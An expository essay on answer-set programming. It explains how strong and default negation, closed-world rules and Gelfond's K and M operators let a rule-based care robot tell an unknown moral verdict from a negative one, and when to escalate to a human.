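# Strong negation and answer-set programming for separating moral ignorance from moral falsity

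## Why a rule-based system needs a third answer

A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives answers to questions. Researchers have used such programs to give machines explicit moral rules, for instance about what a hospital robot may do to a patient. An ordinary logic program has only one kind of negation, which treats any statement the program cannot derive as false. This works well for flight schedules but less well for morality, because a program with no information on whether an act is permitted gives the same output as a program whose rules exclude the act. Answer-set programming, a branch of logic programming that grew out of 1988 work by the computer scientists Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, can distinguish ignorance from falsity.

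The field that writes such moral programs is called machine ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a combination of computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines that act ethically on their own. Its literature search found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. Some people in the field want to prevent harm as machines gain autonomy, while others hope that implementing an ethical theory will help them understand it better.

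Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour logic programming because people can read and check the rules, and because moral rules are mostly defaults, meaning rules that tolerate exceptions. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, add that a robot cannot be trusted just because it passes every trial, since it may still misbehave in the next case. They therefore want robots to perform only those actions that a logic can prove permissible. These arguments assume that the program computes what a human reader takes its rules to mean, an assumption that fails most easily when the rules contain negation.

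### Facts, rules and queries

A fact is a statement that the program takes as given. A rule has a conclusion, its head, and a list of conditions, its body; when every condition holds, so does the head. In the usual notation, the rule

`permitted :- consent.`

reads "disclosure is permitted if the patient has consented". The line `consent.` on its own is a fact, which amounts to a rule with no conditions. A query is a question that a user puts to the program, such as whether `permitted` holds. To answer it, the interpreter (the software that runs the program) looks for rules with `permitted` as their head and tries to derive the conditions in their bodies, then the conditions for those, until it arrives at facts or runs out of rules.

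Rules of this plain kind can establish that the patient has consented, but they never yield a negative conclusion, such as that the patient has not consented. Programmers still wanted negative conditions, and in 1975 the Prolog system from Marseille gained one. It is called default negation, or negation as failure, and is written `not`. The condition `not p` holds when the program gives no ground for p. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, stated that we can conclude not-P if every possible proof of P fails.

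Default negation saves a lot of writing. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, illustrates this with light switches. Under the rule `down_s1 :- not up_s1.`, switch 1 is down unless the program includes the fact that it is up, so the user only has to list the switches that are up. If someone later adds `up_s1.`, the conclusion that the switch is down disappears. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when new information can cancel an old conclusion. Such reasoning suits moral rules, which often have exceptions.

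### The closed-world assumption

Treating a statement as false because a program cannot prove it is only as reliable as the information in the program. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) named the premise behind this step the closed-world assumption, under which whatever does not follow from the database counts as false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the assumption implies that there is no such flight.

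Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and a table of who teaches whom, which lists four of the twelve possible pairs. Taken literally, the table can't be used to determine who does not teach student B, because it contains no negative facts and any of the eight missing pairs might hold. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is teachers c and d, as anyone reading the table would expect. It would be feasible to list eight negative facts, but in a realistic database they far outnumber the positive ones, so it makes sense to leave them out. Reiter allows this only if "there are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school did not know whether teacher a taught student C, it could not use the closed-world assumption.

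For programs with rules, the assumption takes a form known as Clark's completion. Suppose a program has *n* rules with the head *a*, and their bodies are *b₁* to *bₙ*. Each rule makes *a* true if its body is true. The completion adds the converse, that *a* is true only if one of the bodies is:

*a* ↔ *b₁* ∨ … ∨ *bₙ*

A statement that heads no rule at all, and is not a fact either, gets *a* ↔ false.

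In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), Kowalski called it an obvious problem that default negation supplies this "only if" whether or not the rule writer intended it. The logic program he had helped to write for the British Nationality Act 1981 relied on the same assumption. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, the program treated a person as falling under no exception whenever it could not show that one applied. Avoiding this would have required full first-order logic with ordinary negation, which would have been less efficient. Kowalski suggested a milder change, in which rule writers would declare which of their definitions are complete and default negation would apply only to those.

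Whether the closed-world assumption is sound for a given statement often depends on how an institution keeps its records. If a hospital asks every patient on admission whether they agree to disclosure and records each yes, a missing yes is good evidence that the patient did not agree. If staff ask only when the matter comes up, a missing yes is weak evidence, since the patient may never have been asked.

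### A care robot and a blank record

A patient's daughter asks a care robot to disclose the patient's diagnosis. Disclosure is permitted if the patient has consented and forbidden if the patient has refused. The robot checks the record and finds neither, perhaps because nobody ever asked the patient.

One programmer writes the rule `permitted :- consent.` and makes the robot disclose if the query `permitted` succeeds and stay silent otherwise. A second programmer writes `forbidden :- refusal.` and makes the robot disclose unless the query `forbidden` succeeds. Each has correctly translated half of the same policy.

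| The record shows | Rule for "permitted" | Rule for "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Robot discloses | Robot discloses |
| Refusal | Robot stays silent | Robot stays silent |
| Neither | Robot stays silent | Robot discloses |

The programs agree whenever the record has an entry, so a test on complete records would not reveal any difference. They disagree when the record is blank. In the first program nothing supports `consent`, so it is false, and since the completion gives *permitted* ↔ *consent*, `permitted` is false as well. In the second program `refusal` is false for the same reason, which makes `forbidden` false. The programs could disagree about identical patients only because the programmer chose to define a different predicate (the named property) in each, quite possibly for convenience.

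The first programmer's choice is fair as a decision about what to do in the next minute, since medical confidentiality puts the burden on whoever wants to disclose. But the robot should drop the matter only after a refusal; if the record is blank, someone should ask the patient. Silence is not always safe, either. If the daughter is to give the patient's medicines at home that night, she may need to know what they are for.

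Writing both rules into one program does not provide a third answer, although two failed queries can look like one. On the blank record both queries fail, and under the closed-world assumption each failure means "false", so disclosure comes out as neither permitted nor forbidden. Adding the requirement that it must be one or the other makes the program inconsistent. Reiter showed this problem with a database that contains only "Pa or Pb". Neither Pa nor Pb follows from it, so the assumption adds the denial of both, which contradicts the original statement. He also stated a theorem that this cannot happen to a consistent Horn database, in which each clause has at most one positive statement, but such a database cannot express "permitted or forbidden".

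Part of the difficulty is that `not` has two reasonable readings. *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017) illustrates both with a one-rule program, "P if not Q". In one example, Q means that a man's family is safe after an earthquake and P means that he is unhappy. He has had no news, and he is unhappy because he does not know that they are safe, though they may be. In the other example, Q means that Lincoln is alive and P means that he is dead, so "not" has to mean that Lincoln really is not alive. The program and its output are the same in both cases. In a robot's program, `not consent` can likewise mean that the patient did not consent or that the record does not show consent, and the code does not determine which.

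In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) described logic programming's inability to deal directly with incomplete information as an important limitation. They added a second, strong negation to address it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that strong negation requires explicit rules to establish that a statement is false.

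### Permitted, not permitted, not known

The blank record requires us to distinguish three statements: disclosure is permitted, disclosure is not permitted, and the system's facts and rules do not settle whether it is permitted. The first two are about the act and cannot both be true. The third is about the system and is compatible with either of the others.

"Unknown" is not a halfway point between permitted and forbidden. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) also objects to the rigid division into allowed and forbidden actions, but replaces it with levels of ethical risk. Rating a disclosure as moderately risky requires assessing it, and a blank record may leave nothing to assess.

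The words for the verdicts themselves come from deontic logic, the logic of norms. An act is permitted if the norms allow it, forbidden (or prohibited) if they rule it out, and obligatory if they rule out omitting it. The standard definitions start from permission and build the other two from it. Writing ¬*a* for the omission of *a*:

forbidden(*a*) = ¬permitted(*a*)

obligatory(*a*) = forbidden(¬*a*) = ¬permitted(¬*a*)

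*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) still defines the terms this way, although it applies them to doing an act for a particular purpose rather than to the act alone. Kowalski read the Nationality Act similarly. The Act lists situations in which the Secretary of State "may" deprive someone of citizenship, then says the Secretary "shall not" do so unless satisfied on a point about the public good. Kowalski treated "shall not" as the negation of "may" and added the prohibition to the rules for permission as an extra condition.

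In classical logic these definitions are harmless, since failing to prove a permission does not refute it. Combined with the closed-world assumption, they can produce conflicting conclusions. If a program has no rules about an act, it cannot derive a permission to do it, so the act is forbidden. It cannot derive a permission to omit the act either, so the act is also obligatory. If the programmer instead defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", the same lack of rules makes both doing and omitting the act permitted (philosophers call a permission inferred this way weak). This result is consistent, but like the first, it is based only on the absence of rules.

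### Deferral and escalation

When a program reports that it has no verdict, it can defer, escalate or do both. Deferral means holding back the action until more information arrives, and escalation means passing the decision to a person. A robot that stays silent while it searches the hospital's archive for a consent form is only deferring. If it instead begins resuscitation and calls a doctor to decide whether it should continue, it escalates without holding back the action. The two are often combined. As Dyoub and colleagues describe it, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that robots suspend operation and ask humans for guidance when their automated reasoning fails. Twenty years later, *Formal Raising* (2026) likewise has its model report situations in which it cannot reach a decision.

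The right response depends on what is missing. Denecker and colleagues retell an example from Gelfond and Lifschitz about a school that awards scholarships. Students with high grades are eligible, and so are minority students with fair grades. Students whose grades are neither high nor fair are ineligible. The school interviews anyone whose eligibility it cannot determine. Brit belongs to a minority, but the database has no grades for Brit. David has fair grades and does not belong to a minority, and the policy has no rule for such students. The program sends both of them to an interview. A transcript would settle Brit's case, so deferring the decision would be enough. David's case cannot be settled until someone with the authority extends the policy, because more information about him would not help.

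Not acting and escalating to a person both have drawbacks. Some authors hold that a machine should not act autonomously where people disagree about the most ethical course, but Tolmeijer and colleagues object that the decision not to act has a moral dimension too, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia illustrates. Not acting also forgoes whatever good the machine would have done. Escalation takes up nurses' and doctors' time, and they would probably answer each question less carefully if the robot sent them every blank field.

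The opposite danger is that the system fails to hand over a case when it should. A program returns "unknown" only when its rules and facts yield no verdict. If someone has entered a consent that the patient never gave, the program derives `permitted`, and the robot discloses the diagnosis without asking anyone. The practical value of a third answer therefore depends on whether it makes the system hand over the right cases.

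## Two negations and the answers yes, no and unknown

Solvers, the software that runs answer-set programs, use `-p` for the strong negation of p. The literal `-p` holds only if the program contains it as a fact or derives it from a rule with `-p` as its head. Gelfond and Lifschitz called this classical negation in 1991, but most later authors call it "strong" or "explicit" negation because it doesn't obey all the laws of classical logic.

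An atom such as `consents` and its strong negation `-consents` are both literals. A rule of an extended logic program, the kind that Gelfond and Lifschitz defined, has the form

*L₀* ← *L₁*, …, *Lₘ*, not *Lₘ₊₁*, …, not *Lₙ*

where every *L* is a literal and the arrow means the same as `:-`. The head *L₀* holds if the program derives *L₁* to *Lₘ* and gives no ground for any of the others. The two negations can occur together, so `not -p` holds when the program gives no ground for thinking that p is false.

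### From a guess to an answer set

Default negation threatens to make reasoning circular. Before applying a rule with the condition `not p`, we need to know that no rule will yield p, and this may depend on the very rule we want to apply. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, solved this in 1988 by guessing the outcome first and checking it afterwards. They had only atoms and default negation at that point, but the procedure carries over to literals:

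1. Guess a consistent set X of literals, meaning one that never contains both p and `-p`.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not L` where L is in X. Then strike the `not` conditions from the rules that are left, since X makes them true. The result is the reduct, which contains no default negation.
3. Compute the least set of the reduct. Start with its facts, add the head of any rule whose conditions are already in the set, and continue until nothing new appears.
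4. Compare this least set with X. If they are identical, X is an answer set.

A guess X fails if the reduct yields something that X lacks or doesn't yield everything that X contains. Gelfond and Lifschitz described the sets that pass as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold", borrowing the phrase from the logician Robert Moore. Someone who accepts X can ignore the rules that X blocks and the conditions that X satisfies. If exactly X follows from what remains, the person believes everything the rules support and nothing else.

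Some programs have no answer set. With the single rule `p :- not p.`, the guess {} leads to {p} and the guess {p} leads to {}, so neither is stable. A program can also have several answer sets. The rules `p :- not q.` and `q :- not p.` together have two, {p} and {q}, and Gelfond and Lifschitz saw no reasonable way to prefer one. They therefore applied their 1988 semantics only to programs with exactly one stable model.

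The three answers are also easiest to define for such programs. If the single answer set contains p, the answer to the query p is yes. If it contains `-p`, the answer is no, and if it contains neither, the answer is unknown. (Programs with several answer sets need the operators K and M.)

### The care robot with two negations

The care robot's policy now takes two rules:

```
permitted(disclose) :- consents.
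-permitted(disclose) :- refuses.
```

Neither rule contains `not`, so step 2 leaves the program unchanged for every guess, and the program's least set is its only answer set. We add the fact `consents.` or `refuses.` if the patient's record supports it.

| The record shows | Answer set | Is disclosure permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | {consents, permitted(disclose)} | Yes |
| Refusal | {refuses, -permitted(disclose)} | No |
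| Neither | {} | Unknown |

A refusal and a blank record now lead to different answers, and it no longer matters whether the programmer defines "permitted" or "forbidden". In *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski proved that swapping an atom with its strong negation throughout a theory makes the same swap in the conclusions and changes nothing else. If we replace `permitted` with `-forbidden` and `-permitted` with `forbidden`, the robot reaches the same verdict on every record.

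The second rule uses a separate atom, `refuses`, instead of `-consents`, because a patient nobody has asked has neither consented nor refused. If the rule used `-consents`, any proof that the patient never gave consent would forbid disclosure outright, and the robot would have no reason to ask.

To make the robot act on an unknown verdict, we add a third rule:

`ask_human :- not permitted(disclose), not -permitted(disclose).`

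Suppose the record is blank and we guess {}. Neither verdict is in the guess, so step 2 strikes both conditions and `ask_human` becomes a fact. The least set of the reduct is {ask_human}, which differs from {}, so the guess fails. If we guess {ask_human} instead, the reduct is the same, because this guess also contains neither verdict. The reduct's least set is again {ask_human}, which matches the guess.

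No other guess succeeds. Nothing in the program yields `consents` or `refuses`, so no reduct yields either verdict. The guess {permitted(disclose)}, for instance, deletes the third rule and leaves a reduct whose least set is empty, so assuming the permission is not enough to derive it.

When consent is recorded, the guess {consents, permitted(disclose)} also deletes the third rule, and the remaining rules derive exactly that set, so the robot discloses without asking anyone. Gelfond and Lifschitz's scholarship program, which sends Brit and David to an interview, uses a rule of the same form.

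Rules with strong negation work in one direction only. In classical logic, "if q is false, then p" is equivalent to "if p is false, then q". Gelfond and Lifschitz used two programs, quoted in Lierler (2024), *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, to show that their rules behave differently. Both programs contain the fact `-p.` Adding the rule `p :- -q.` gives the answer set {-p}, while adding `q :- -p.` gives {-p, q}. In classical logic, q would follow in both cases. So a permission on other grounds, such as a court order, does not lead the care robot's program to conclude that the patient never refused.

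Lierler explains the answer "unknown" through the situations that an agent considers possible. In a program without strong negation, a stable model describes a single situation, in which every atom missing from the model is false. An answer set with strong negation may fit many situations. If it contains only "Mary is a student" and "John is male", John may or may not be a student. On this reading, the empty answer set of the blank record fits situations in which disclosure is permitted and others in which it is not.

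This reading treats the program as somebody's knowledge about a subject. As Lierler points out, most users of answer-set programming instead use it to solve search problems, such as timetabling. They write down the constraints, and each answer set is one solution. If a solution doesn't list an exam for Monday, the exam is not on Monday. The meaning of a missing literal therefore depends on what the program is used for.

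### The railway crossing

The usual illustration of the two negations is a vehicle at a railway crossing. A programmer could write either of these rules:

```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

The first rule lets the vehicle cross if the program cannot derive that a train is coming. The second lets it cross only if the program can derive that no train is coming. The rules differ only if the program contains neither `train.` nor `-train.`. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) notes that this can happen when faulty sensors send no signal. The first rule would then let the vehicle drive onto the tracks. Alferes and colleagues make the same point about a driver who did not bother to look.

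The choice of negation is a safety decision because it determines what the vehicle does when information is missing. *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues, 2019) calls the second rule the safer one. Crossing in front of a train can kill everyone on the bus, while waiting for a train that isn't coming only delays them by a few minutes.

But when the head of a rule is itself a precaution, default negation is usually safer than strong negation. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* describes a bus program with the rule `-cross :- not -train.`, which forbids crossing unless the program can derive that no train is coming. If the rule were instead `-cross :- train.`, the program would not forbid crossing when the sensors were dead. The robot's `ask_human` rule uses default negation for the same reason.

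In a criminal trial the harms of the two errors are different again. Alferes and colleagues compare a rule that acquits defendants if they are proven not guilty with one that acquits them unless there is enough evidence of guilt. Anyone who accepts the presumption of innocence will want the second rule, which uses default negation.

Writing `-train` in the crossing rule also moves part of the problem elsewhere, because some other rule has to derive `-train`. In the bus program that rule is

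`-train :- not train, wear_glasses.`

If the driver is wearing glasses, failure to see a train counts as evidence that there is none. Without the glasses, the program derives `-cross`. If someone later deleted the glasses condition, the careful rule `cross :- -train.` would give the same results as the careless one. A safety reviewer therefore has to check every rule that can derive the negative literal, as well as the rule that uses it.

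A third action can cover the case in between. Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014), in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, repeat an earlier program of Leite's:

```
cross :- -train.
wait :- train.
listen :- not train, not -train.
```

They use it to show how an update can go wrong. Suppose a train comes, the driver waits, and the train passes. If we now replace `train.` with `-train.`, the driver crosses and may be hit by a second train. The correct update only withdraws the old evidence, so that the driver listens again. Slota and colleagues express it by allowing default negation in the head of a rule, as in `not train.`

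The same mistake can happen with patient records. When a consent form expires, the record should return to blank. If a clerk enters a refusal instead, the robot treats the matter as settled and stops asking for consent.

### Closed-world rules for single predicates

Strong negation does not require us to give up the closed-world assumption. We can state it for one predicate at a time, with a rule of the form

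`-p :- not p.`

The rule does not affect other predicates. Gelfond and Lifschitz noted that once a program contains the rule, `not p` and `-p` are interchangeable in the bodies of other rules. Kowalski had wanted rule writers to declare which of their definitions were complete, and this rule does that in one line.

The rule can also carry a condition, like the one about the driver's glasses. If a hospital records every yes but does not put the question to every patient, a suitable rule is

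`-consents :- asked, not consents.`

If staff asked a patient for consent and no yes is on record, the program derives that the patient did not consent. If nobody asked, it derives nothing about the patient's consent.

Some predicates never need strong negation. Bartholomew and Lee (2013), in *A Functional View of Strong Negation in Answer Set Programming*, quote Lifschitz's distinction between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" predicates. When a symmetric predicate does not apply to an object, the answer set contains its strong negation, whereas for an asymmetric predicate the answer set only lacks the atom. In the hospital rule, `asked` is asymmetric because staff log every time they ask. The code does not mark it as asymmetric, so a query about `asked` can return "unknown" when the intended answer is no. The answer "unknown" is meaningful only for predicates that the programmer has treated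 as symmetric throughout.

We could also close the verdict itself, in either direction:

```
-permitted(disclose) :- not permitted(disclose).
permitted(disclose) :- not -permitted(disclose).
```

When the record has no information on whether an act is permitted, the first rule makes the act prohibited and the second makes it permitted (in the weak sense). On a blank record with only the first rule added, guessing {-permitted(disclose)} reduces that rule to the fact -permitted(disclose), so the guess is an answer set. The same is true of {permitted(disclose)} with only the second rule added.

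| The record shows | Neither rule added | First rule added | Second rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | No | No | No |
| Neither | Unknown | No | Yes |

The last two columns repeat the two programmers' disagreement from the beginning, but each programmer's assumption is now a separate line in the program, which a hospital's ethics committee could read and object to. Neither line is right for every act. Confidentiality is a reason to use the first line for disclosing a diagnosis, but a robot that needed explicit permission to open the curtains would be of little use.

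Either rule also disables `ask_human`, because every answer set now contains one of the two verdicts and the conditions for asking never hold. The solver gives no warning that the rule for asking can no longer apply. I expect this mistake is easy to make in a large program, where one person writes the rule for asking and another adds a default months later. If both defaults are present, a blank record produces two answer sets, one with each verdict.

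### Neither p nor -p, or both

In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, which is the law of the excluded middle. In an answer set, either p or `not p` always holds, because a literal is in the set or it isn't, but p and `-p` can both be missing. Alferes and colleagues defend allowing this gap with the example of an employer who hires qualified candidates and rejects unqualified ones. The excluded middle implies that the employer hires or rejects every candidate, which leaves no room for interviewing the unclear cases. They add that the law gives odd results when a property doesn't apply, since it implies that a chair is either happy or unhappy.

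A programmer who wants the excluded middle for one statement can, in many solvers, write a rule with "or" in its head, such as "`permitted(disclose)` or `-permitted(disclose)`". A similar requirement made the robot's program inconsistent when the closed-world assumption applied to everything. Here, the rule produces two answer sets for a blank record, one for each verdict. It adds no information about the patient, but it is harmless as long as the software that reads the result checks both sets.

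The opposite case is a program that derives both p and `-p`. Suppose a patient signs a consent form and later tells a nurse that the family must not know. If the record contains both `consents.` and `refuses.`, the rules yield both `permitted(disclose)` and `-permitted(disclose)`. No consistent set passes the test, so the program has no answer set.

The 1991 definition instead gave a contradictory program one answer set containing every literal, much as anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming* distinguishes this inconsistent answer set from having no answer set, and notes that two programs can be equivalent under one convention but not the other. Solvers today generally report that a contradictory program has no answer set.

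This follows from how solvers handle strong negation. As Aguado and colleagues explain, a solver normally treats `-train` as a new atom, say `train'`, and adds an integrity constraint that forbids `train` and `train'` from holding together. An integrity constraint is a rule without a head, used "to rule out unwanted situations", according to the user guide from Potassco, the group behind the widely used solver clingo. clingo treats `-p` in this way and prints "UNSATISFIABLE" when no answer set remains. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (2019), a common standard for solver input, accordingly classes both an atom and its strong negation as "classical atoms". Because the translation is simple, *Pearce's Characterisation in an Epistemic Domain* (2025) mostly leaves strong negation out of its definitions.

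The solver thus enforces only that `p` and `-p` never occur together. The programmer's rules must supply everything else about `-p`.

If one program covers the whole ward, a contradiction in a single patient's record leaves the care robot with no answer set for any patient. The `ask_human` rule does not help, because there is no answer set for `ask_human` to belong to. The surrounding software might even treat disclosure as permitted, because a check that `permitted(disclose)` holds in every answer set is trivially true when there are none. The software should therefore check that an answer set exists before it reads any verdict.

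Rewriting the two rules avoids the contradiction in the first place:

```
permitted(disclose) :- consents, not refuses.
-permitted(disclose) :- refuses, not consents.
```

If the record contains both entries, each blocks the other's rule, so the program derives neither verdict and the robot asks a person. A hospital that wants the refusal to take precedence can drop the condition `not consents` from the second rule. If it keeps the condition, "unknown" can mean either missing or conflicting evidence, and the nurse who gets the question will want to know which it is.

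Contradictions can also help reveal a fault. Slota and colleagues describe two sensors that report on the same critical condition. One reports p and the other `-p`, so the program has no stable model and somebody has to find out what is wrong. Once a technician has repaired the sensor that reported p, withdrawing p should make the program usable again. Slota and colleagues found that an earlier method for updating programs failed to recover even then, and designed one that does. They could not use the usual translation into new atoms because their method resolves a conflict by letting the head of a newer rule override the head of an older one, and the integrity constraint that the translation adds has no head.

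In other cases the fault lies in an assumption. Alferes and colleagues give the example of a car that runs unless it is broken, together with the fact that it does not run:

```
runs :- not broken.
-runs.
```

The program contains no information that the car is broken, so it derives `runs`, which contradicts the fact. A mechanic would conclude that the car may well be broken. Alferes and colleagues add the rule `broken :- not broken.`, which blocks the default assumption that the car is in order. They rely on a semantics in which an atom can remain undefined. Under answer-set semantics this rule would not help, because the program would still have no answer set.

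### Nelson's logic and the varieties of strong negation

Strong negation is older than logic programming. *On the Relation between Weak Completion Semantics and Answer Set Semantics* (2019) traces the distinction between strong and weak negation to the logician David Nelson, who introduced it for intuitionistic logic in 1949. In intuitionistic logic, a statement counts as true only if it has a proof, and "not A" means that assuming A leads to a contradiction. Nelson added a negation that requires direct evidence against A. To refute "A and B" in his sense, we must refute A or refute B; showing that they cannot both be true isn't enough. Dimiter Vakarelov later studied the same negation combined with classical logic.

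In 1997 David Pearce connected Nelson's negation with answer sets in a system called equilibrium logic. As Aguado and colleagues present it, an atom can have one of five values: proved true, true by default, undefined, false by default, and proved false. The two default values occur only during the test of a candidate answer set. In an answer set, each atom is proved true, undefined or proved false, which corresponds to the answers yes, unknown and no.

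Alferes and colleagues use "strong" and "explicit" for two different negations. Neither holds by default, and neither obeys the excluded middle. Their strong negation uses a constraint that p and `-p` cannot both hold, which supports inferences in both directions. Their explicit negation has only a one-way rule, which lets us infer `not p` from `-p`.

In one of their examples, a university evaluates its staff. At least one of Keith and Paul is a good researcher, and we learn that Paul is not. With strong negation, it follows that Keith is a good researcher, and Keith, who has won a teaching award, gets a positive evaluation. With explicit negation, evidence against Paul does not quite prove that he is a bad researcher, so it follows only that Keith is believed to be a good one, which is not enough for a positive evaluation.

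Another example shows a drawback of the constraint. Translated to the care robot, it looks like this:

```
permitted :- not -permitted.
-permitted :- not permitted.
-disclosed :- not permitted.
disclosed.
```

The first two rules are the opposing defaults, which on their own give one answer set for each verdict. Under the third, the robot does not disclose without permission, and the last records that it did disclose. The answer set with `-permitted` would have to contain both `disclosed` and `-disclosed`, so it is eliminated. The remaining answer set contains `permitted`, so the program derives that the robot was allowed to disclose the diagnosis from the fact that it did.

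Alferes and colleagues, whose own version of the example is about going to church and the existence of God, object that a conclusion should depend only on the rules that lead to it. Their program uses explicit negation in a semantics that allows undefined values, and it draws no such conclusion. This semantics is also easier to compute, since the software can start from a query and ignore unrelated rules. However, they showed that the two negations coincide under answer-set semantics. Answer-set programmers can therefore use the names interchangeably, but switching negations won't prevent this kind of backward inference. To prevent it, they have to avoid rules like the third, which presents an obligation as if the robot always fulfilled it.

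All of these programs apply strong negation to single atoms. Aguado and colleagues extended it to compound conditions. In their example, three trains should be passing at once, and an alarm should go off if one of them is known to be missing. Standard syntax requires negating each train separately, while theirs allows the strong negation of "train 1 and train 2 and train 3". This would be useful for a policy about a child's diagnosis that requires both parents' consent. The strong negation of "the mother consents and the father consents" holds once the program derives that one of them does not consent. If the mother has agreed and nobody has reached the father, it does not hold, and the verdict can remain unknown. Default negation of the same condition would hold whenever the program had not derived both consents.

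Nelson's logic already allowed such combinations, but Aguado and colleagues found that it conflicts with answer-set programming when default negation occurs inside strong negation, as in `-(not p)`. In Nelson's version, `-(not p)` is equivalent to `p`, so the rule "p if `-(not p)`" reduces to "p if p" and its only answer set is {}. In Aguado and colleagues' version, it is equivalent to `not not p`, and the rule has two answer sets, {} and {p}. They made the change because programmers expect to be able to replace `not not not p` with `not p` anywhere, and in Nelson's version doing so can change the result. They also showed how to translate their compound conditions into ordinary rules that existing solvers can run. For a program like the care robot's, which negates only atoms, both versions give the same answer sets.

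## Knowing across several answer sets: the operators K and M

The `ask_human` rule worked because each of the care robot's records led to a single answer set. Records often lead to several. If a note records only that one of two things is true, for example, the program has an answer set for each possibility. Conflicting norms can have the same effect. Gelfond noticed that rules like `ask_human` fail on such programs and proposed two operators, K and M, first in *Strong Introspection* (1991) and then in *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information* (1994).

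When a program has several answer sets, the answer to a query p is yes if every answer set contains p, no if every answer set contains `-p`, and unknown otherwise.

### Mike's interview

Gelfond's example extends the scholarship program from his work with Lifschitz. In the rules below, X stands for any student:

```
eligible(X) :- high(X).
eligible(X) :- minority(X), fair(X).
-eligible(X) :- -fair(X), -high(X).
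interview(X) :- not eligible(X), not -eligible(X).
```

The last rule is meant to send every student whose eligibility is undetermined to an interview with the scholarship committee. It works for Brit and David, whose records each lead to a single answer set.

About Mike, the college knows only that his grades are fair or high:

`fair(mike) or high(mike).`

This gives two answer sets:

- {high(mike), eligible(mike)}
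- {fair(mike), interview(mike)}

In the first answer set, Mike is eligible, which blocks the interview rule. In the second, the program has no information that he belongs to a minority, so it derives neither verdict on his eligibility, and the interview rule applies. The answer to `eligible(mike)` is unknown, as it should be. But the answer to `interview(mike)` is also unknown, even though the policy requires an interview.

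Truszczyński (2011), in *Revisiting Epistemic Specifications*, explains that the interview rule fails because, like any other rule in the program, it applies within each answer set separately, whereas the policy is about all of them together. No single answer set can show that Mike's eligibility is undetermined, because that depends on how the answer sets differ. Shen and Eiter (2015), in *Evaluating Epistemic Negation in Answer Set Programming*, describe default negation as local for this reason and contrast it with a global negation that is evaluated across all answer sets.

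The problem remains without the word "or". Gelfond replaced the fact about Mike with two opposing defaults, `fair(mike) :- not high(mike).` and `high(mike) :- not fair(mike).`, and got the same answer sets.

The college could still make its program work by interviewing anyone whose interview appears in at least one answer set. That would be enough for Mike but would not help the care robot in the next case.

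### One of two forms

Suppose the hospital gives patients two forms, one consenting to disclosure and one refusing it. A nurse remembers that the patient signed one of them, but nobody knows which, and the form is missing. The robot's program is now

```
consents or refuses.
permitted(disclose) :- consents.
-permitted(disclose) :- refuses.
ask_human :- not permitted(disclose), not -permitted(disclose).
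```

A reduct that contains "or" may have no single least set. The test for an answer set therefore requires the guess to be minimal, meaning that it satisfies every rule of the reduct and no smaller part of it does. Two guesses pass:

- {consents, permitted(disclose)}
- {refuses, -permitted(disclose)}

Both answer sets contain a verdict, which blocks the fourth rule, so neither contains `ask_human`, even though the robot does not know whether it may disclose the diagnosis. Mike's program at least derived an interview in one of its answer sets.

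The robot's next action depends on the software around the solver. Unless the user requests more, clingo stops after the first answer set, so a robot that acts on that set alone would disclose or stay silent depending on the order of the search. A more careful robot would disclose only if every answer set contained the permission. It would protect the patient's confidentiality, but it would not ask anyone to look for the form.

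The rule also handles new information badly. The robot asks a person when the record is blank, but it stops asking once the nurse adds that the patient signed one of the two forms, even though the verdict is as uncertain as before.

### K, M and world views

K and M apply to a collection of answer sets. If W is such a collection and p is a literal, then

K p is true in W if every set in W contains p

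M p is true in W if at least one set in W contains p

Gelfond read K p as "p is known to be true" and M p as "p may be believed to be true". He used the term "strong introspection" for the ability to survey all the answer sets at once.

Leclerc and Kahl (2018) note in *A survey of advances in epistemic logic program solvers* that `M p` is equivalent to `not K not p`, so M is a convenience. However, `M p` is not equivalent to `not K -p`. On a blank record, the program does not establish that disclosure is forbidden, so `not K -permitted` is true. But no answer set contains `permitted`, so `M permitted` is false.

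The four possible records give these values (with `permitted` short for `permitted(disclose)`):

| The record shows | K permitted | K -permitted | M permitted | M -permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | True | False | True | False |
| Refusal | False | True | False | True |
| Neither | False | False | False | False |
| One of the two forms | False | False | True | True |

The last two records both lead to the answer "unknown", but M distinguishes them. If the record is blank, someone should ask the patient, while in the other case a search of the filing cabinet may be enough. Mike's eligibility is true in one answer set and undetermined in the other, so `M eligible(mike)` is true and `M -eligible(mike)` is false. Gelfond mentioned that "unknown" could be split into more informative answers, but he did not need the split for his own examples.

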